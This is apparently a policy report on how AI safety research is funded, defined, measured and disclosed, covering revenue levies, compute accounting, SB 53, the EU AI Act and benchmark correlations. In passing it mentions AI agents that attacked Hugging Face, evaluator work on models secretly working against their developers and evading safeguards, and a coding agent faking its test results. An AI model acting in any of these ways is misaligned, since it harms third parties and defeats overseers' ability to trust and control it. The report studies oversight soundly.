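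Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team expected the outcome of AI to depend mainly on solving alignment, and that the Foundation now considers alignment one part of a larger task. That view is defensible, because an aligned model can still put people out of work or help a criminal. It also means the headline commitment is a poor guide to how much money alignment research will get.

The Foundation is not independent of OpenAI. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. Zaremba, who runs the resilience grants, co-founded OpenAI and spent more than a decade there before moving to the Foundation in March, according to the newsletter Sources. The Foundation's wealth also depends on OpenAI's success. If a grantee's findings caused OpenAI's shares to fall by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.7 billion on its end-of-2025 holdings, more than it expected to give away in a year. It could still fund research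 critical of OpenAI, and its mission requires it to put humanity's interests first. But a researcher who wanted to study whether OpenAI should stop training a model would be better off with another funder.

Other donors also depend on AI valuations. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). This projection covers all causes and isn't a commitment to fund safety research. Coefficient Giving has granted $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. That is about the same as the Alignment Project's entire first round.

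Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming a "derivative of frontier AI valuations". If AI companies' share prices fell, donors would have less to give just as developers came under pressure to cut their own safety budgets. Donors can reduce this risk by selling shares early and investing the proceeds elsewhere. The OpenAI Foundation would find that harder, because its stake gives it some of its influence over the company.

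### What a 1% levy on Anthropic would raise

A 1% levy on Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue for the first half of 2026 would have raised $163 million, only about 1.8% of the $8.95 billion the company spent on computing and infrastructure in that period. But Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million, according to The Indian Express, and absorbing the whole levy would have increased that loss to $856 million. The company could have recovered nearly all of the levy by raising prices 1%, if customers had bought as much as before.

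| Fund or commitment | Amount | The $163 million as a multiple |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project | $7.5 million | 22 |
| AI Safety Fund, initial commitments | Over $10 million | Up to 16 |
| Alignment Project, first round | About $36 million | 4.5 |
| OpenAI Foundation, all grants in 2025 | About $41 million | 4 |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience grants close to final in June 2026 | Over $130 million | Up to 1.3 |
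| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | $160 million | 1 |
| Nuclear Waste Fund, fees in a typical year | About $750 million | 0.2 |
| OpenAI Foundation, one-year pledge for all programs | At least $1 billion | Up to 0.16 |

EconoTimes puts OpenAI's revenue in November 2026 at an annual rate of about $50 billion, so a 1% levy on the company would raise around $500 million a year. Half a year of that levy would exceed the first rounds of the UK and industry funds combined. If the rest of the industry also paid, the total would be several times larger.

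With $163 million, an independent fund could pay for about 270 projects of the average size in the Alignment Project, or for one organization like Resolution. Many small grants would suit theoretical work, where most attempts will fail and a few researchers can make progress with little equipment. Experiments on large models would need bigger grants, mostly for compute.

The income would be unsteady, though. Anthropic's revenue was $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, so the same levy would have raised $11.6 million. Few research fields could use a fourteenfold increase in one year, especially one with so few people to assess proposals. The levy would also raise less if revenue fell, and AI revenue doesn't always meet forecasts. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's recent quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

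A reserve would make the income steadier. If the fund spread each payment over five years, the $163 million would support about $33 million of research a year, almost as much as the first round of the Alignment Project. Later payments would add to this. The fund could then promise a team five years of salaries from money it already held. Spreading payments would delay some research, which matters if dangerous systems arrive within a few years, so the fund should be free to spend faster on urgent work. It should also keep its reserve where the government cannot count the money towards its own budget, as the Nuclear Waste Fund shows.

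### Independence and access to models

Independent funding is most useful for research whose results might hurt whoever pays for it. A developer has little reason to finance a study that could delay its next product, and a levy makes it pay anyway. But a levy does not give outside researchers access to unreleased models, which a developer can withhold or share only with researchers it trusts.

OpenAI has recently offered outside evaluators much more access. In November 2026 it announced agreements with four of them, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the task, they can use source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, and talk to the engineers. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.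 METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

An outside researcher with grant money but no agreement with OpenAI could do none of this. But OpenAI chose the evaluators and agreed the scope of each project with them. Goodfire will publish what it finds, but the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI made these agreements after the Hugging Face attack and said they support its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI might be less generous once public attention fades.

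Independent funding does not fully protect a team that needs this kind of access. If its next project depends on a developer's goodwill, it has a reason to soften its criticism, even when a foundation pays every salary. Resolution, for example, wants to build stronger partnerships with frontier developers. It probably needs them for the research it plans, but its donors should ask what happens if a partner dislikes a result.

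The best solution is to treat payment and access as separate duties. Drug companies must give the FDA their trial data to get a drug approved for sale, regardless of who pays the reviewers. A law could likewise require AI developers to give qualified researchers secure access to their models, while a levy paid for the research. Developers could protect trade secrets and delay the publication of dangerous details, but they could not withdraw access because of an unfavorable finding. They might also have to supply some compute, since grantees could otherwise wait months for enough chips.

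Until such a law exists, funders can choose the source of money to suit the type of research. Theory and experiments on openly available models need no permission from a developer, so they suit a levy, government grants or philanthropy. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers, for instance, did most of their work on small open models. Studies of a new model during training will mostly happen inside the company for now, so requiring the company to spend a share of its own budget on them is more practical. Independent evaluators should check a sample of the results.

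### Liability, insurance and a tax on chips

Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent harm, but that reason is weaker when a disaster would cost more than the company owns, because the company cannot lose more than that. Victims also have to show who caused the harm. Liability funds independent research only if a court or a settlement provides for it.

Insurance can make liability more credible. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each US nuclear site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all US reactor owners share the excess, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. This makes about $16 billion available in total. Every owner therefore has a financial interest in how its competitors run their plants. AI developers in such a scheme would have a similar reason to share safety research and report a careless rival. The scheme would need a limit, above which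 the public would bear the loss.

A tax on AI chips would raise money before any harm occurs, and the proceeds could go into the same independent fund as a levy. The government would collect it from a few chip makers or importers, who would pass the cost on to cloud companies and developers. As a rough guide, 1% of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026 is about $90 million, a little over half of what the revenue levy would raise. A chip tax at the same rate would raise less, because the bill also covers costs such as electricity and buildings.

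A charge on AI companies' compute spending could give the fund a steadier income than a charge on their revenue. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, according to The Indian Express, and it must pay most of this even if its customers buy less than expected. A 1% charge on those payments would bring in about $2.7 billion over the life of the contracts. The fund could keep paying researchers through a fall in AI revenue, when companies would be most tempted to cut their own safety work.

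## What counts as safety spending?

AI companies have no agreed definition of safety spending, so a developer can report a much larger safety share by choosing a broader definition. Dual-purpose work, which makes a model both safer and more capable or easier to sell, is the hardest to classify. A useful report would list that work separately from both safety and other spending. It would also give safety's share of money, compute and staff side by side, because the same program can be a small share of one and a substantial share of another.

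### One company, four safety shares

A hypothetical company uses 100 units of compute for R&D, 70 to train more capable models and 30 for work that someone might reasonably call safety.

| Work | Units of compute | Safety share if the company counts this row and those above it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alignment research | 6 | 6% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 6 | 12% |
| Filters against misuse | 8 | 20% |
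| Training models to follow instructions | 10 | 30% |

The company could report any of these figures without lying. If a law required a safety share of 15%, the company would comply only under the two broader definitions. Its managers could also raise the figure from 12% to 20% by rewriting a definition, without changing how the company used its chips. Even 30% would miss the one-third target that Bengio, Hinton and others proposed in 2023.

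Few people would object to counting alignment research as safety spending. Tests for dangerous capabilities are slightly harder to classify, because they reduce risk only if the developer acts on the results, and its engineers can use the same results to see where a model needs to improve. The tests should still count, because a developer has to find a danger before it can respond to it.

Designing a misuse filter is safety research, though not alignment research. Running it on customers' requests is an operating cost, which Larsen and Dean put in a category outside R&D. If the invented company used all 8 units to run existing filters, it should remove them from both the safety figure and the total. That would leave 12 units of safety work out of 92, or 13%.

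### Work that serves two purposes

Training models to follow instructions is the most disputed category, partly because it grew out of safety research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. The technique gave developers more control over their models and also helped turn those models into products people would pay for.

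Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that, for its 6% figure, Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally.

If the invented company counted safety work the way Anthropic does, it would probably report 12%, or 20% if misuse filters also count. Infobae's examples of Anthropic's safety work don't make clear whether they do. Alignment research alone probably took less than 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute that week, because the 6% also includes tests.

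Anthropic's rule settles ties, but most dual-purpose projects will have more of one benefit than the other. Suppose a project uses 10 units of compute and 60% of its benefit goes to safety. If Anthropic classifies each project by its larger benefit, all 10 units count as safety. Splitting the compute in proportion to benefit would count 6 units, and Larsen and Dean's stricter rule would count none. Anthropic calls its figures conservative, which is a fair description of how it treats ties but may not be true of the method as a whole.

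It is also unclear how to tell whether two benefits are equal. A fix that stops a coding agent from faking its test results makes the agent both more honest and more valuable to customers, and those gains have no common unit. Splitting the spending proportionally would make the problem worse, even if it looks fairer than an all-or-nothing rule, because a company would have to defend a separate percentage for every project.

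How dual-purpose work is counted matters most if safety spending becomes compulsory. In Gan's model, a regulator loses little by fixing a constant safety share before knowing how well the research will work, unless the research also advances capability. If companies could meet a compulsory share with dual-purpose work, the rule might speed up the development it was supposed to make safer.

### Counting doubtful work as capability

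The strictest approach comes from people who want to slow AI development. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition for laws or voluntary commitments that would limit how much compute companies use to improve AI. It was published on the forum LessWrong on November 17, the same day Larsen and Dean released their plan. Larsen commented on drafts of the post, so the two proposals are not independent.

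Westover and Sheffield divide a company's compute into "capabilities activities", which the limit would cover, and exempt work, which includes "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". The word "narrow" suggests that contributing something to safety or to a product would not be enough for a project to qualify.

They set three aims for the definition:

- limiting the compute for capabilities activities should substantially slow AI progress;
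- this should remain true even if companies change or redescribe their work to avoid the limit;
- reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even when they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would be very simple and would meet all of these aims. Westover and Sheffield reject this definition because exempting safety work lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety, and exempting product work gives outside users access, which spreads both power and information about what models can do. If the exemptions prove too hard to judge, they would consider dropping one or both.

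In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research go uncounted. Suppose a law limits the invented company to 15 units of capability research. If the company passes off 10 more units as safety work, it does 25 in total, two-thirds more than the law allows. If an official instead misclassifies 10 units of safety work as capability research, those units count toward the 15. The company may cut some useful safety work, but its capability research still cannot exceed the limit.

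This preference makes sense for a limit on capability research, but it would give companies a reason to choose safety projects that are easy to classify over those that work best.

Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little compute as negligible, however the definition classifies them. That works for limiting capability research, but not for measuring safety spending. Misclassifying 1 unit changes the invented company's 70 units of capability training by 1.4%, but its 6 units of alignment research by 17%.

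Some spending goes to neither capability research nor safety research. A company could comply with a limit on capability research by selling more of its compute to customers or leaving chips idle, without doing any safety research. A regulator that wanted both slower development and more safety research would need separate definitions of capability research and safety research. Work that met neither definition, or plausibly met both, would need its own line in the accounts.

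Larsen and Dean accept that they cannot define capability research precisely. Their central examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models internally to support any of these. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies cannot use exempt compute to make large capability gains. That standard may be enough for a limit on capability research, where the main concern is large training runs. It is less useful for measuring a safety share of a few percent, because the disputed projects could easily be as large as the whole safety total.

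### When safety scores measure capability

A company could classify its work honestly and still achieve little if its safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem, and its title refers to presenting work as safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves everything else. More capable models often do better on safety tests, so a company could train a larger model and advertise the higher scores as progress on safety.

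To measure the overlap, Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination explained 70.8% of the variation, so they used it as a general capability score. Mixtral 8x22B, for example, scored 4.85, while the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

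They then ranked the models on each safety benchmark and compared that ranking with the models' capability ranking. They did the same with training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the models. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings match exactly, and one near zero means they are almost unrelated.

Two of the benchmarks test whether people like a model's answers, which many researchers used as a measure of alignment. In MT-Bench, a language model grades answers in 80 conversations. In Chatbot Arena, users vote for one of two anonymous models.

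| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---:|---:|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

Ren and colleagues considered correlations below 40% low. They noted that the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and concluded that the alignment benchmarks largely measured capability. They also tested base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants. Some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench, even though the chat models had received the training that the benchmark is supposed to reward.

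Comparing the alignment benchmarks with the 67.5% average slightly overstates how much they resemble capability tests. That figure is the average correlation between one capability test and another, while the table shows each benchmark's correlation with a summary of 12 tests. If the summary explains 70.8% of the variation, a typical capability test should correlate with it by about 84%, the square root of 0.708. MT-Bench's correlation is close to this, but Chatbot Arena's is well below it, so users' votes probably also reflect something besides capability.

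The correlations also do not show what caused the higher scores. A company that can afford to train a larger model can usually afford more alignment training too, so scores would rise with model size even if the alignment training was responsible for the better answers.

The study is now two years old, and tests of whether people like a model's answers reveal little about whether it would deceive them. The study also did not examine any company's budget, so it is best read as a warning about choosing tests. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict from arguments alone which benchmarks would be independent of capability, so they recommend reporting the correlation for every new safety benchmark. This would also help funders, because if scores on a benchmark rise whenever developers train a larger model, a grant to raise them further may pay for improvement that would have happened anyway.

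Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark with a low correlation can still be bad. Even a weak model would score perfectly on a test that counted only refusals if it refused every request. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has since warned against judging safety by refusals alone. Anthropic's example is a model that refuses every question about suicide and so fails to direct a person in crisis to help.

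Anthropic recommends testing whether a model's answers make harm more or less likely, not just what the model can do. It also wants developers to measure how often models refuse harmless requests, and to test long conversations, because people often obtain dangerous information gradually. It wrote that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". Because Anthropic sells models partly on their safety, this admission is more credible than praise for its own tests would be. Spending figures need the same caution, because a developer can pay for a safety test that isn't informative.

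### Is safety too embedded to count?

A developer can respond to any low figure for its safety effort by saying that safety is part of everyone's work, as Anthropic did when it objected to Glass.ai's staff count in March 2026.

This is partly true. An engineer who removes instructions for making pathogens from the training data may do more for safety than a researcher with "safety" in their job title. Safety work and other work also share some costs, such as the software that assigns jobs to chips. And if a company employed a large safety team but ignored its advice, a separate safety budget would make the company's practice look better than it is.

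But a company with no dedicated safety work could make the same claim just as easily. The claim also does not show that Anthropic cannot produce a useful figure. In September 2026, six months after its objection, Anthropic published its own measurement of how it allocates compute. It evidently found a way to separate safety work from the rest, even if it had to make some debatable decisions.

Companies that claim tax relief for research already deal with a similar problem. They often have to estimate how much of each employee's time went to qualifying work, because the same people also do other work. These estimates are imperfect, but tax authorities still treat research as measurable.

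A reporting rule could require developers to divide their R&D into safety, capability and dual-purpose work. If the invented company counted misuse filters as safety research, it would report 20% safety, 10% dual-purpose and 70% capability. Readers who thought instruction-following mattered for safety could add the 10% to the safety share. The company would not need to decide which purpose was more important.

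The rule should also make it harder to decide a project's purpose after the fact. When staff request compute for a large job, they could record the reason for it and whether the company would still run it if it had no commercial value. A "yes" would be fairly good evidence that the project is safety research. For dual-purpose work, the answer might be that the company would run a smaller version, and only the extra compute would then count as safety.

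Companies would have to publish their definitions and keep them the same from year to year. If they changed one, they could recalculate the previous year's figures, as they do when they change an accounting method. Larsen and Dean also propose that companies publish descriptions of about 30 projects they classify as non-capability work. The projects would be chosen at random, with those using more compute more likely to be picked. Outsiders could then judge whether the label was reasonable, which they could not do from a single percentage.

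### Money, compute and staff

Even with a perfect definition, the safety share depends on whether a company measures compute, people or money. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on R&D compute and employs 1,000 researchers who cost $1 million each. Safety teams use 6% of the compute and include 15% of the researchers.

| Measure | Total | Safety | Safety share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Compute | $5 billion | $0.3 billion | 6% |
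| Researchers | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| Money | $6 billion | $0.45 billion | 7.5% |

The money share is an average of the staff share and the compute share, weighted by cost. It is close to the compute share here because compute makes up five-sixths of the budget. In a company that spent more on salaries than on compute, it would be closer to the staff share.

A large training run also affects the three measures differently. If the developer spends another $5 billion on one, safety's share of compute drops to 3% and its share of money to 4.1%, while its share of researchers stays at 15%. The safety teams have the same resources as before, but the new model may be more dangerous, so the lower shares could still mean that safety research is not keeping up.

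A developer can devote a low share of its compute to safety without neglecting it, because some valuable safety research uses very little compute. In Chen and colleagues' study, about 1,600 half-hour attempts to fix alignment failures took about 800 chip-hours, not counting the compute needed to run the agents. That is less than 0.003% of the roughly 31 million chip-hours Meta used to train the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, so such work would barely register in a frontier developer's compute share.

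Staff numbers are hard to count reliably, but they better indicate whether a company has people who understand the problem. Money is the easiest measure to compare with government grants and philanthropy, but it depends on prices, so a pay rise for safety researchers would increase spending without adding any research. Compute is the best measure of what a company gives up for safety when chips are scarce, provided the figures are adjusted for differences between older and newer chips.

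Safety teams may use little compute because they need little or because the company neglects them. To help readers tell which, a company could report how much compute its safety teams requested and how much they received. A 6% share of compute for safety would be much less worrying if the teams got everything they asked for than if they got a quarter of it. Teams that expect a refusal may ask for less, though, so the company should also report which safety projects it delayed or cancelled for lack of chips.

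## How can safety spending be reported and checked?

California, New York and the European Union require large AI developers to explain how they manage serious risks, but not to disclose how much they spend on safety research. A draft prospectus for Anthropic's share sale also omitted its total safety research spending. Under a November 2026 proposal, developers would publish audited accounts of how they use their compute. These accounts could measure capability research fairly well, but safety research uses such a small share of compute that the likely error could be larger than the figure itself.

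### What the law requires now

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. These documents do not have to include figures for the developer's safety budget, staff or computing time.

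Under the law, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore face a penalty for inventing a high safety share, but not for publishing no figure. The maximum is also small for the largest companies, such as Anthropic, which took in $1 million about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

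New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, as amended, closely follows the California law. It requires a similar framework and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act does not require developers to disclose a safety budget either.

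The EU comes closest to asking about resources. Its AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to meet them. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to give the people who manage systemic risk "appropriate" resources, including staff, money, information and compute, but the code doesn't set an amount or share. Signatories send detailed documents to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

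The AI Act also requires providers to document how much compute they used to train a model, and the AI Office can request that figure. To comply, developers must be able to count their compute, but EU law does not require them to report how they divide it between safety and everything else.

| Rule | Amount or share of safety spending | What it asks about resources | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
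| California, SB 53 | Neither | Nothing specific; the developer describes its practices | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Neither | Nothing specific; the developer describes its practices | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Neither | Appropriate staff, money, information and compute | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

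A legislature could pass a short amendment to SB 53 requiring developers to report the share of their spending that goes to safety each year. The law already defines which developers it covers, requires them to publish a document and bans false statements in it, so the figure could go in that document. The amendment would need to define safety spending and provide for an auditor, but it wouldn't need to create a new agency.

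### What investors can find out

To sell shares to the American public, a company must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft that Reuters reviewed in September 2026. Anthropic has since revised the document several times, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, mentions new AI safety text in an amended version, so the final prospectus may disclose this spending.

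Securities law probably did not require disclosure of the total. US accounting rules require a company to report its total R&D expense for each period, but not to break it down by purpose. The company must also include in its prospectus any other material fact needed to keep the rest of the document from misleading investors. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

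It is debatable whether safety spending passes that test. On the assumptions used earlier, Anthropic's safety compute cost roughly $390 million in the first half of 2026, more than half of its $693 million operating loss. But that is only 2.4% of revenue, and investors can already see the R&D total that should include it. A company that says only that it takes safety seriously would probably not have to publish a figure, because courts tend to consider such statements too vague for investors to rely on. A company that told investors it devoted "a large part" of its research budget to safety would be in a weaker legal position if it gave no figure to support the claim.

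Another rule might make safety spending public. Listed companies must disclose each business segment's significant expenses if these are regularly reported to the company's chief decision-maker. If a chief executive got a monthly report on safety spending, and the amount was large enough to count as significant, the company might have to publish that amount. But this also gives companies a reason not to compile such a report.

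Anthropic has shown that it can break down its spending when investors want to know. Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, reports that $2.4 billion of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 supported paying customers. The other $6.5 billion is 73% of the bill, the same share that Gan gives for an unnamed frontier lab, so Gan's figure is very likely Anthropic's. Anthropic also estimated that customers who broke its rules generated 5–7% of its revenue between January and September. It is hard to say exactly which customers count as rule-breakers, so Anthropic published a range, and it could do the same for its spending on safety research.

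SEC staff can also ask for more detail when they review a prospectus. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* reports that Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank through five confidential amendments and the public filing of October 26, then disclosed a total of $895.4 billion a week later. According to the article, not every such change results from an SEC request. Staff could still ask for the cost of safety research, and would have the most reason to when a company uses safety to appeal to investors.

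Anthropic also has a duty that most listed companies lack. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, which must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with a stated public purpose. Delaware requires such companies to report to their shareholders on this at least every two years. The board chooses the standards for measuring progress and must provide objective facts based on them.

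The board could make an audited safety share one of those standards. This would be the easiest route for Anthropic, since it needs neither a new law nor competitors' agreement. But a later board could easily abandon it, and Delaware law does not require an outside audit.

### Verified compute disclosures

Larsen and Dean call their reporting scheme Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. It would produce the audited figures that their proposed cap on capability research relies on, but a company or regulator could adopt the reporting without the cap.

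The company would start by recording every job that runs on its chips in one database. Each entry would show the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. For a research job, it would also include the code and datasets, links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started, and a link to the agent that started it. One researcher's instruction can start a long chain of jobs, and without these links a reviewer might see thousands of small jobs and not know which project they belonged to.

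For customers' requests, the log would show which model answered, how many tokens (fragments of text) it processed, and whether the conversation was later used for training. It would normally include the conversation itself. Under some contracts, the developer keeps no record of what the customer writes, so an auditor would know how much compute those requests used but not what they were for.

Next, the company would sort the jobs into capability work, including all dual-purpose work, and everything else. AI classifiers and human staff would share this task, since a large developer runs too many jobs for people to read them all.

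The company would then convert the hours from different chips into a common unit, such as equivalent hours on an Nvidia H100. Suppose a safety team uses 1,000 hours on old chips and a capability team uses 1,000 hours on new chips that do three times as much work per hour. The safety team has half the raw chip-hours but only a quarter of the computing power. If the company assumed that the new chips were only twice as fast, the safety team's reported share would rise to a third. This is why Larsen and Dean want each company to publish its conversion ratios.

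The company would also estimate its idle compute, including spare machines, downtime and new equipment not yet in use. The result might look like their example, which uses an invented company.

| Use of compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---:|
| Capability R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers, where the conversations also feed into training | 2% |
| Serving customers, all other requests | 19% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% |
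| Other R&D, including safety research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Larsen and Dean draw the 2% as part of serving customers, but the shares add up to 100% only if the 2% is separate from the 19%. They also count the 2% as capability work in their headline figure, which is 66% for this company.

They suggest that companies publish these figures every two weeks, together with their methods, possible mistakes, and an estimate of the error. An independent auditor would verify the disclosure. The audit is the last step in their list, but in practice the auditor would have to start before publication, because the disclosure is supposed to include discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve.

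Larsen and Dean want developers to publish the figures in documents where false statements carry a penalty. They suggest starting with the framework that SB 53 already requires, then moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated law with stronger penalties. They expect that a chief executive and board who had to sign the figures would check them more carefully. This is plausible, because executives who sign financial accounts have similar reasons to make sure their staff have not misled them.

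### How accurate would the figures be?

A company could misreport its compute by leaving some out of its records or mislabeling it. This would not always involve deliberate deception. A manager who knows that the company wants a low capability figure may decide every doubtful case in the way that lowers it. Executives may also not know what some of their staff are doing.

Larsen and Dean think that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, where a company would have a lot to gain from cheating. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat, but this figure does not come from a trial.

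The effect of the 6% error depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6% of all the company's compute, the invented company's true figure for capability R&D would be between 58% and 70%, which is accurate enough to show where most of the compute goes. But the true figure for other R&D, reported as 4%, could be between zero and 10%, so an auditor could not tell a company that did no safety research from one that did more than twice as much as it claimed. If the error is instead 6% of each reported figure, the 4% would be accurate to within a quarter of a percentage point.

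The scheme also has no separate category for safety research. Its "other R&D" category covers any research that barely improves capabilities, so the 4% is an upper limit on pure safety research. To report its safety share, a company would have to split that category and add another for dual-purpose work. It could use the same logs for both, so the extra work should be small once the database exists.

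Auditors could make the total more reliable by comparing the logs with bills. Anthropic rents much of its compute from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and it does not control their invoices. If the invoices covered 100 million chip-hours and the logs only 90 million, a tenth of the compute would be missing from the logs. This check would not work as well for chips that a developer owns, though electricity use would give a rough estimate. It also would not help verify the labels, because an invoice does not show what the chips were used for.

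Companies would need to count safety spending in the same way before it could be compared. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that technical ambiguities create loopholes in laws that depend on development cost or compute. It proposes seven principles for accounting standards, meant to reduce gaming, allow consistent use across companies and countries, and avoid discouraging responsible work on risk. The last aim matters because, if a law applied to any model above a certain amount of compute and safety tests counted towards that amount, a developer could avoid the law by testing less.

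An accurate account of compute would not show whether the safety research was any good. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) considers a wider kind of audit, in which third parties assess the safety and security practices of leading AI companies. An accountant with some engineering help could establish that a safety team used 6% of the chips, but only a specialist could judge whether the team's tests would detect a dangerous model.

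### Evaluators inside the company

Auditors usually examine a company's records after the reporting period has ended. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed permanently embedding independent evaluators in frontier developers. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, organizations such as METR would get ongoing, employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, training processes and safety practices. By thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will accept such evaluators without waiting for the rest of the industry.

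Embedded evaluators could see things that never reach a spending report. If a company moved ten safety researchers to a product launch for three months, its annual safety headcount might not change, but an evaluator who attended their meetings would notice. Evaluators could also ask staff what a project was really for, which is often the only way to classify dual-purpose work correctly.

Embedded evaluators who share an office with a team for a year may become reluctant to criticize it. They are also few and expensive, and their time is probably better spent on dangerous models than on checking budgets. It would make sense for accountants to verify the totals and for embedded evaluators to examine a small sample of the doubtful projects.

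### Other measures

Compute logs contain little information about people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) presents 14 metrics that track how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still oversee it. The metrics do not measure safety spending directly, but several would make a spending report more informative.

| Metric | What it measures | Use in a safety spending report |
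|---|---|---|
| Researcher time | How staff divide their time among R&D activities | Counts safety work by people outside safety teams |
| Researcher headcount | Number and seniority of AI researchers | Provides the total for a staff share |
| Compute distribution | How compute is divided among R&D activities | Provides the compute share |
| Capital share | Compute spending as a percentage of all AI R&D spending | Shows how much weight the compute share deserves |

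Researcher time is the most useful addition to spending reports. Developers say that outside counts of safety staff miss people who do safety work as part of another job. If 500 engineers each spent a tenth of their time on safety, their work would equal that of 50 full-time staff, but a search of job titles would find none of them. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring time with automated tracking software, which would be more reliable than asking people to remember how they spent it. Employees may object to being tracked, and the company would have to address their privacy concerns.

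If a company published its capital share and the shares of its compute and staff devoted to safety, readers could estimate the share of its spending that goes to safety without seeing its budget. They would average the compute and staff shares, using the capital share to set the weights.

Chan and colleagues also want companies to track whether AI tools speed up safety research as much as capability research. They think safety research may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. Suppose a company puts 6% of its effort into safety and 94% into capabilities. If AI tools double the output of the capability teams but raise the output of the safety teams by only a fifth, safety's share of total output falls from 6% to 3.7%, but the company would still report a safety share of 6%.

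Ratings are a cheaper way to compare companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade developers on areas like risk assessment, governance and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, none of the eight companies scored above a C+. The experts relied on public documents and a survey that companies could decline to answer.

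A letter grade is easy for journalists, customers and job applicants to understand, so it can put some pressure on companies, but it is poor evidence of spending. Reviewers who depend on public information tend to favor a company that writes good documents over one that does good work and says little about it. The index could make some use of this reliance on public information by giving marks for a published and audited safety share, since a reviewer can easily check whether one exists.

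### Objections

Developers can reasonably worry about trade secrets. A rival that saw a company's compute figures every two weeks could tell when the company had begun a large training run and might guess when its next model would appear. Holland & Knight lists trade secrets among the legal risks of agreements to slow AI development, along with antitrust law, which restricts some coordination between competitors. Detailed figures could add to the antitrust risk by letting competitors follow each other's plans.

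An annual percentage would reveal much less than a fortnightly one. Anthropic has already published a safety share for one week in July, and evidently did not think this revealed anything vital. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish if they explain why and keep the full version. A safety report could follow the same rule, with the details going only to the auditor and regulator.

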